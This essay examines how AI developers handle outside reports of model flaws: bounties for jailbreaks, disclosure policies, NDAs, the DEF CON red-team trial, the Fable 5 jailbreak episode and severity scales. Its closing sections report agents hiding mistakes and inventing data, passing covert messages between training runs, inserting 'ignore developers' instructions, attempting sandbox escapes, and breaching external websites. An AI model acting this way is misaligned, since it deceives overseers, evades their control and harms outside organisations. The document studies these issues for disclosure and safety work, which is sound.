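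Researchers can report other jailbreaks to Anthropic by email. The security bounty rules that the company published in May 2026 exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but researchers may email reports of them with enough detail for staff to repeat the problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 2025 has a similar invitation with a different email address. Because Anthropic invites these reports, Barton-Cooper and Gleave go slightly too far when they write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to send a biological jailbreak. It is less clear whether sending one is safe, since Anthropic promises in the 2025 policy not to sue people who follow its rules but lists adversarial testing of models among the exclusions.

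### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google announced a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws on October 6, 2025, in Kotsovinos and Flynn's *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. By then bug hunters had earned more than $430,000 for reporting flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The article lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, though Google encourages people to report them through other channels.

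Google excludes fewer prompt attacks than that list suggests. Longpre and colleagues compared reporting systems and found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three, sending only content violations elsewhere. Someone who relied on the news report might not disclose a prompt injection that Google would have paid for.

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why an earlier version of the programme excluded jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who uses it, so its impact on users is hard to assess. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to write rules for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude harmful uses that other tools already make possible, such as getting an answer that is already online.

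The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session works for an insulting poem, which only that user will see, but not for weapon instructions, whose victims would be people who never used the chatbot. Duplicates are a more serious problem. If a model has hundreds of jailbreaks, a company that pays for each one may keep buying variations. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid some of these duplicates by paying only for universal jailbreaks on fixed sets of questions, but as a result they hear about fewer kinds of failure.

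Google also holds that content problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that a bounty is the wrong way to deal with them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. That is a good reason to collect jailbreaks, but it doesn't refute Google's view on hallucinations or bias, which a filter trained on a few cases is much less likely to fix.

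Google prefers people to report such content inside its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried its reporting tools. They could give a response a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but they got no acknowledgement and could not track the report. A separate form for illegal content came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither tool let them describe the jailbreak method, so Google's staff would see the harmful answer without learning how someone had obtained it.

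According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks and content problems from their programmes, which focus on ordinary security flaws such as access to other people's accounts. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed that address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

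One unanswered email isn't enough to establish how SpaceXAI treats reports in general, though a report this serious should have been hard to overlook. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may play a part, since a record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who have warned of this incentive, but they have no direct evidence that it led any company to ignore a report. An understaffed safety team could also explain the lack of a reply.

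The main programmes differ widely in what they pay for:

| Programme | Open to | Accepts | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Anyone | Software vulnerabilities | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone | Agent hijacks, leaks, evasion of account controls | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 |
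| Anthropic cyber channel | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None |
| Google AI reward programme | Anyone | Security and abuse flaws | $20,000 |

None of them offers a standard reward for an ordinary wrong answer, however many people receive it.

### What 264 AI companies accept

The big developers are more welcoming of outside reports than most of the industry. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They took the companies from lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for policies on each company's website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They read the 168 documents they found and recorded which AI flaws each company accepted or excluded.

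They found no reporting channel for 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% paid for at least some reports, 16% had a formal programme without payment, and the remaining 8% offered little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that make their own models, about half mentioned AI and only 8% lacked a channel.

Among the other 82%, only seven companies explicitly rejected reports about AI. Many others had general security policies that might cover an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had fixed a prompt injection even though its policy never mentioned AI. Researchers who read such a policy can't tell whether the company would pay for a report about an AI flaw, or even welcome one.

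Where policies did mention particular flaws, Piao and colleagues counted how often companies accepted them:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

These counts are small (the 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks comes from three of eleven mentions), but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies readily accept reports of flaws that expose their data or let someone copy a valuable model, and are much less willing to accept reports about what the model tells people.

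The most common reason for an exclusion, given by eight companies, was that the reporter could not show enough impact. Seven said the behaviour was expected, five that it could not be reproduced reliably, four that the risk was low, and two that a direct fix was impossible. A hallucination may be open to all five objections and still mislead many people.

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, yet only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. OpenAI appeared in about a quarter of the misinformation cases, but it declared such problems "strictly out of scope" for its bounty. These figures may overstate the gap, because most of the database comes from news stories, and journalists are more likely to cover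 a chatbot that spreads misinformation than a security flaw that a company has quietly fixed. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track content problems through dedicated reporting tools and by monitoring use, even if bounties don't pay for them.

Rules also tend to lag behind research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but Google and Microsoft were the first companies in the sample to explicitly accept reports of such attacks, in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection. Policies are changing quickly, and the study's data end in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty. Piao and colleagues then counted OpenAI among the companies that sent AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel. They placed Meta among the nine most supportive companies, which is consistent with Barton-Cooper and Gleave because a company can accept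 many kinds of AI report and still exclude jailbreaks.

The study excluded businesses that merely install a chatbot on their website, so it would not have covered the pharmacy in the invented example. The researchers' preliminary impression was that smaller companies using ready-made AI had not yet addressed AI flaws in their policies. Parents are most likely to encounter the dosing error in this kind of product. Piao and colleagues want companies that build on someone else's model either to forward relevant reports or to tell people which model they use and where to report its flaws.

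### What the forms ask

A reporting form can discourage people from reporting a flaw that is in scope. Of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only three let people report anonymously. The lack of anonymity could discourage someone who found a flaw at work, or who broke a company's terms of use to find it. Nine systems allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

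The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The shortest was OpenAI's security form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, with four required fields. The longest, with 15 required fields, was from ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's project on attacks against AI systems. Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, who disagreed about the ideal length. People who file reports wanted as few obstacles as possible, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to act. A developer with a short form will probably get more reports but spend longer working out what happened.

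The forms often left out questions that would have helped. Recipients told the researchers that they urgently need to know whether a flaw is already public or soon will be. Only Google and CERT, a centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, asked about this.

Only one of the twelve systems, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on reporting child sexual abuse material. Possessing or submitting evidence of it may be a crime, even if a model generated the images. A person who finds a model producing such material therefore has a strong reason to delete the evidence instead of reporting it.

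### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree with developers that some secrecy is necessary, because criminals or terrorists may use a dangerous jailbreak if a researcher publishes it before the developer can fix it. Anthropic asks people who report security flaws to coordinate publication with the company "to prevent potential harm to our services, customers, and other parties". Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to agreements that continue after the flaw is fixed, such as the one for Anthropic's model safety bounty. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

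Software researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company fixed it, and could privately warn other affected companies. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an agreement for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI companies have abandoned the older custom and copied software bounties' recent bad habit of requiring such agreements. In their view, the agreements now protect reputations more than the public.

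The risk of misuse is a better argument for long secrecy than reputation. A jailbreak that no longer works on one model may work on another, and a detailed description may help someone find a variation that the fix missed. But if other models are vulnerable, their developers need to know, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether participants may tell them. Anthropic's much more open policy for ordinary security flaws asks researchers to report a flaw to every affected AI company and promises never to restrict such reports. Anthropic could apply the same rule to jailbreaks without letting anyone publish the method.

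Companies can also warn each other directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with an agreement for sharing this sort of information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to disclose how much they use the agreement.

A company that requires a non-disclosure agreement still sees what participants find, but its picture suffers if the agreement changes who takes part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that skilled people are already staying away, and point to largely critical comments about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest on the technology forum Hacker News. One commenter described the work as very much within their interests but said that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". These comments are weak evidence, because people with complaints are more likely to comment and a forum can't show how many good applicants the contest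 attracted. But academics and independent researchers often depend on publishing their work, so a permanent ban on doing so probably deters some of them.

Those who refuse to sign may post their jailbreaks on X, where the developer learns of them at the same time as everyone else. Others could sell them. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may turn to the black market. This is a good argument for paying researchers, but it doesn't justify requiring them to stay silent after the flaw is fixed.

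Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a personal interest in the answer, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They nevertheless propose a modest compromise. Researchers would keep harmful answers and complete prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also inform governments and other affected developers. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent clearinghouse to handle the reports.

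Anthropic's cyber channel already offers most of these freedoms, so it could show whether greater openness leads to more leaks. It will be a poorer test of whether openness attracts more reporters, because it pays nothing. If few people use it, Anthropic won't know whether the terms or the lack of payment kept others away.

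## How developers sort and grade reports

Reports within a programme's scope go to triage, where staff have to simplify them because a company with thousands of reports needs a short list of things to fix. Some of the details they drop would help the company judge how often its model fails.

### From inbox to repair

Staff usually first try to reproduce the failure. With ordinary software this is often enough to tell whether the bug is real, but a failure as rare as the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose will probably not appear in a few tries. If staff record only "could not reproduce", nobody can later tell whether they tried three times or three hundred, and three unsuccessful tries are almost worthless as evidence against the complaint.

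Staff also look for duplicates. Suppose twelve parents report the wrong dose in the same month. Staff keep one report and close the other eleven, which is sensible because there is only one problem to fix. But the dosing error then takes up one line on the developer's list, the same as an obscure failure that one expert took weeks to find. The developer loses track of how many people found the error independently, which was evidence of how easily others will run into it. The closed reports may also contain details that the remaining one lacks, such as a different model version.

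Duplicates can noticeably change a total. Anthropic uses Claude to find vulnerabilities in other people's open-source software, and its *About this dashboard* (2026) says that three of the programme's totals fell between October and November because the company had been counting many duplicate findings separately. Claude had found all of them, so the repeats revealed little about how many people would have noticed each bug. Anthropic keeps the duplicates in a public ledger and labels them, and a bug bounty could do the same with repeat reports.

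A single severity grade also hides disagreement between reviewers. One reviewer might call the dosing error minor because it is rare, and another might call it serious because it could put a child in hospital. If they settle on "medium", the record shows neither view. Anthropic's dashboard avoids this by keeping up to three grades for each vulnerability, from Claude, an outside security firm and the software's maintainers.

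Staff must then assign the report to a team. The wrong dose might come from the model, the pharmacy's instructions or the software that passes on the child's weight, and a different team would handle each. A team that controls only one of these may fix what it can and miss the real cause. When staff later mark the report "fixed", they may mean that they removed the cause or only that the reporter's exact wording no longer triggers the failure.

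Finally, someone should reply to the reporter, who may be the only person able to correct a misunderstanding. For example, a parent who never hears back can't point out that staff entered her child's weight in kilograms.

### A trial at DEF CON

In August 2024 the hacking conference DEF CON 32 hosted an early test of a reporting process designed for AI. At the event, called Generative Red Team 2, hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. In two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024). To qualify, a flaw had to be significant, supported by evidence and inconsistent with the model's documentation, which the organisers had deliberately made too ambitious.

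The judges wanted statistical evidence, because any language model fails sometimes. Suppose a safety filter is documented as missing 1% of harmful requests. A hacker who tries 500 harmful requests should find about five that get through. Submitting those five would prove nothing new, but 50 would show that the documentation is wrong. The organisers' software recorded every prompt and response, so participants could not make the model look worse by showing only its failures.

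To save time, the judges checked each report quickly and fully reviewed only those that passed. They sent most submissions back at the first stage, usually because the hacker had found one more example of a known kind of failure. This frustrated people who were used to software bugs, where one working example is enough. So during the first day the judges added a $50 reward for interesting single failures, alongside $500 for systematic ones. Hackers could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so by evening the judges stopped paying for single failures.

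One security engineer was annoyed by both the original standard and the later change, but he kept talking to the judges and learned to build a statistical case. He earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small early payments.

Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false. The documentation seemed to allow this use, so the judges changed it to rule this use out. The change took little effort, but it protects only people who read the documentation and follow it.

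The organisers also learned from the reports that they had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than they had realised, which made jailbreaks easier. Many of the reports partly reflected this setting, which participants could not see. The team that trained OLMo would have been the wrong place to send those reports.

The judging was only partly independent. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases, but the final decision rested with a panel from the developer, the Allen Institute, and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes. The panel's job was also fairly easy. Most submissions concerned the content filter, and McGregor and colleagues suspect that the panel could judge every submission partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds. A wider public would report problems involving medicine, law or local customs, which need specialist judges.

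### When testers can't prove the problem

The in-house testers who thought the April 2025 update to GPT-4o felt "off" could not have met the DEF CON standard. They were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's rules for model behaviour well, but the company launched the update.

The testers' complaint was vague. OpenAI acknowledged that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination, but used those results mainly to track progress. The people deciding whether to launch therefore had to weigh an impression that fitted no blocking category against trial results showing that users liked the update.

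The trial's results were weaker evidence than they seemed because the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind that OpenAI had used in training. A model that had learned to please people would be likely to do well in it. The testers, by contrast, were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI afterwards promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good. It also planned to let users opt in to an early trial and give direct feedback. The promise helps staff whose opinions the company already respects, but an outsider with the same vague feeling would still struggle to be heard through a bounty program that requires a reproducible failure.

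### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026 a much more specific report led the US government to restrict two models within days of their release. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

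Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes but no details of the threat. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

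Amazon's report may not have been the only cause. CyberScoop reported that a second researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 had also alarmed the administration.

Anthropic and the government judged the same finding differently. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

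Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty pioneer and critic of non-disclosure agreements. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read the report. The researchers had tested Fable 5 on code with known vulnerabilities and others they had planted. Fable 5 refused one request about this code but helped with another, which Moussouris considered ordinary defensive work. She did not think the researchers had bypassed the safeguards. She is well qualified to judge, but Anthropic chose her as a reviewer and nobody else could check her account against the report.

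Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. It found that many less capable ones, including its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit, so an attacker would have gained nothing from these outputs. The tests do not establish what the same approach might have produced with harder code, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. But the government's testers at CAISI agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

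Although Anthropic considered the finding minor, it worked with the government on a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The filter also flags harmless programming requests more often and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the new version scored 54.8% on a software-engineering benchmark, about ten points below the model's June score, while scores on professional tasks outside programming barely changed.

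Moussouris had warned that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that this had happened, and that organisations without access to Mythos 5 would suffer most. By Anthropic's account, a report that exposed little danger had made the product worse for many legitimate users. A developer that wants to show it takes a report seriously can easily overreact, especially when the government is watching.

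In response to the episode, Anthropic also promised to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and to notify the government quickly of significant findings. It also opened the cyber jailbreak channel on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that developers and governments needed a common way to grade jailbreaks. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grade depends on four criteria:

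| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes much skill and many tries | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is public or very easy to find |

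Staff add up the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, they stop there and give the jailbreak level 0, however broad or easy it is. They may raise the final level, for example if no quick repair exists or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to discover Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe because it would have given attackers something new. If someone got a current model to find Log4Shell today, the capability gain would be zero, since every security scanner already detects it. The same model behavior would be graded differently because attackers now have other tools, so a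 developer can't treat changes in grades over the years as a measure of its safeguards alone.

The discoverability score depends partly on who found the jailbreak. The score is zero if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, so the same technique could get a higher grade if it came from someone the company did not trust. The best evidence of discoverability would often be the number of people who found the jailbreak independently, but a company loses this count when it merges duplicate reports without recording how many there were.

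### Grading one's own failures

The Amazon report would probably rate level 0 or close to it on this scale, because Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same outputs. Anthropic had made this argument to the government before it published the scale. Comparison with weaker models may well be the right way to grade a jailbreak, since a technique that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. But the grade then depends heavily on a test that the developer runs itself, with models and methods it chooses, and the rule against lowering a grade is little protection if the original scores are too low.

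Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues more broadly that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will lack credibility. It recommends moving the work to a body with broader membership, such as OWASP, a software-security organisation that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that rival project, but the companies do have the conflict of interest he describes.

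He also draws on the history of CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity score for software vulnerabilities. Organisations used it for years to decide what to fix first, although the basic score ignores whether anyone is exploiting a vulnerability and how exposed the affected system is. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced mandates based on CVSS with a method that considers such factors. A jailbreak scale could have the same weakness, because a technique that does little harm in a customer-service chatbot could be disastrous in an agent that controls a company's live systems.

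In November the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style rating, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). A shared scale would make it harder for one company to invent rules that suit it, but the companies would still be grading jailbreaks of their own models.

Readers can compare a company's own grades with the results of outside tests. In July FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compared four models' safeguards under identical conditions. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed against attacks costing under $300. FAR.AI has commercial ties to developers because it also tests models for them, but it did not make any of the four. A test like this can't grade each new report as it arrives,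 so developers will have to do most of the grading themselves.

### Machine-written reports

AI has made reports much easier to write, and triage teams in ordinary software security were the first to feel the effects. The best-known case is curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. During 2025 its maintainers received more and more AI-written reports of problems that did not exist. LWN recounts how Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, tried to stop them. He required people to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped only a little, and at the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards.

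By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), junk reports were no longer a problem, although almost every report involved AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the junk began. The loss of rewards may have driven away people seeking easy money, but Stenberg attributes the improvement mainly to better tools in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

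Good reports can overwhelm maintainers too, because each one needs careful checking. Stenberg spends most of his working days on them, and in *ignore the slop* he calls the high volume of good reports a much harder challenge than the junk. AI tools, like many human reporters, still struggle to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug or to judge how serious one is. When someone scanned curl with Claude Mythos in May, the results listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After hours of checking, the maintainers accepted one, of low severity.

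Stenberg also notices very detailed duplicate reports, which he takes as a sign that the reporters used AI. These duplicates make it harder to count independent finders, because two people who ran the same model on the same code have not really made independent discoveries. However, a malicious person with that model could probably find the flaw too.

Figures from HackerOne suggest that curl's experience is not unusual. Rice reported in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that the platform received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. About 25% were valid in both periods, so the number of valid reports rose by about as much, from roughly 6,700 to 11,700. Critical and high-severity problems made up 32% of the valid reports, up from the usual 26–28%. HackerOne has the submission records, but it also sells help with triage and so benefits from alarm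 about the workload.

Commentary that treats the increase in reports as noise is therefore wrong. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026), described large numbers of low-quality and fake reports and named curl among the victims. It appeared on May 15, more than three weeks after Stenberg had announced that curl's junk problem was over. Some programmes still receive many bad reports. GitHub described a sharp rise in submissions that showed no real security impact, alongside growth in legitimate ones. According to HackerOne's figures, triage teams had about 5,000 more valid reports and about 15,000 more invalid ones to deal with in March than a year earlier.

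Repairs are not keeping up with discoveries. Rice found that organisations fixed only 19% more vulnerabilities than a year earlier. Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects by November 2 and knew of patches for 629. A developer that counted repairs to estimate how many flaws people were finding would now greatly underestimate the number.

These figures concern software, and AI developers may not see the same pattern in reports about their models' behaviour. But they are also tempted to save time by trusting people they already know. HackerOne now uses AI to do an initial sort and remove duplicates, and it holds researchers responsible for whatever they submit, even if a machine wrote the draft. Bugcrowd, which handled the DEF CON reports, filters submissions for commercial clients by each reporter's past success. McGregor and colleagues wanted this filter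 for future events, to reduce the judges' workload and block people whose claims did not match their data.

Such filters disadvantage newcomers. Banned reporters can return under new names, so a programme learns little from the absence of a bad record and gives more weight to a good one. A parent reporting a wrong dose for the first time has no record, so the programme cannot use account history to distinguish the parent from a spammer with a new account.

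## Failures that outside reporters seldom see

Better triage doesn't help with a failure that no outsider has seen. Some failures happen inside the company, and others are too rare for a tester to encounter. Some cause harm over weeks, and some mainly affect people nobody has asked to test the model. An outsider may also see a failure and find it too dull to report, or test a model that behaves well in response to signs that it is being tested. A failure can go unreported for several of these reasons at once.

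### Inside the company

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. It had discovered all six during training or evaluation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest to October 2025.

In one case, models used an internal software store called Artifactory as a message board, passing requests and answers between training runs that should have been separate. In another, an unreleased model added instructions to ignore developers' messages to summaries of its own work. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, models also tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data. Nobody outside OpenAI could have seen any of this. In the other three cases, models uploaded files to the public internet or searched it for access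 keys that people had accidentally exposed. But a stranger who found one of those files would hardly have guessed that an AI model had uploaded it without permission.

Six cases are a small sample. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff tried to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents caused no known harm.

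A day earlier, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) had cited a much lower number from Reuters, whose source said OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. Both numbers may be right. The two dozen were probably cases staff had already examined, while the tens of thousands were probably single runs in which a model did something wrong.

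Low failure rates can still produce many failures. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could finish the task only by escaping its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and it tried to do so in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, Anthropic would record 10,000 escape attempts in about 670,000 runs. According to Mills, companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more.

Staff can miss a failure even with full access. Roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the message board behind the Hugging Face hack, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent each other. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

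### Cases that outsiders found first

Outsiders can sometimes detect a failure inside a company when its agents leave traces on public websites. On September 4, independent researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers. AI agents had made about 17,000 posts there, many of them sharing answers to timed research tasks. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

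The researchers told the public first, but OpenAI almost certainly knew already. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), a wiki moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting the posts. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on June 21, and the posts stopped the next day. OpenAI had treated the episode as a research matter rather than a security one and not disclosed it.

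The RubyGems case is a better candidate for a failure that OpenAI had missed. RubyGems is a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. In May its security team found hundreds of malicious packages and paused new registrations. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx concluded from the packages that OpenAI's agents had uploaded them (*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, 2026). OpenAI had not told RubyGems. OpenAI said that the agents' tasks were benign, according to Constantin (*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). By September 15 it was investigating the researchers' report.

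Willison (2026), in a post also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, thought OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its own logs or known about it and kept quiet. OpenAI's investigation makes the first explanation somewhat more likely, but doesn't prove it.

Volunteers soon found more. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents that edited a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki and used exposed access keys to collect crime statistics from an FBI site. Another group of volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that most of these finds were small and that the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company.

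Transluce searched the public records of urlquery.net, a service that checks web links for threats. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found agent activity there from March 6, at least two months before the incidents others had reported. They could link only some of it to OpenAI.

OpenAI found other cases itself. Its review after the Hugging Face hack led it to notify dozens of outside organisations, according to *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026). Agents had posted the 53 images as unlisted links, so outsiders had little chance of finding them. In mid-August, OpenAI also learned that its agents had broken into Australian government websites in June, including a data portal for Medicare, the public health system. It notified Medicare on September 10, and the prime minister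 announced the breaches on September 23.

Outsiders still contributed evidence in the Australian case. Smalley and Greig reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) that OpenAI had judged activity at a fourth site, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, too minor to disclose because it "seemed consistent with public access". Cable and colleagues found a few hacking attempts against that site, but no sign that any succeeded. OpenAI may have been right that the agents obtained only public data, but the attempts matter for understanding how agents behave when they can't get data openly.

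Some later findings concern other developers' models. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes an October report by volunteers that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models had tried to get past website restrictions during public benchmark runs. Anyone can run a public benchmark, so the models' developers may have had no record of these runs until the volunteers published their report.

Outsiders who work from public traces can establish what agents did, but seldom why. Kitts and colleagues, for example, could not read the agents' reasoning. The traces may also become scarcer. OpenAI has cut the research environments involved in the Australian breaches off from the live internet and gives agents stored copies of web pages instead. This precaution is sensible, but it makes similar misbehaviour more likely to stay on OpenAI's own systems.

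The public will then depend more on what OpenAI chooses to publish. Under its new rules, OpenAI will disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but complex cases can take longer. Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, points out that the rules are voluntary and that OpenAI can still keep some cases secret.

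### Rare failures

Suppose a model fails at random with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n, so a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs about 3/p runs. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, that is about 3,000 runs, or 100 hours of work at two minutes per run.

A tester who never sees a particular failure in 3,000 runs can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that its rate is below about one in 1,000. If people use the model ten million times a day, a failure at that rate happens 10,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that it happens less than once a day, testers would need about 30 million runs without the failure, equal to three days of use by everyone.

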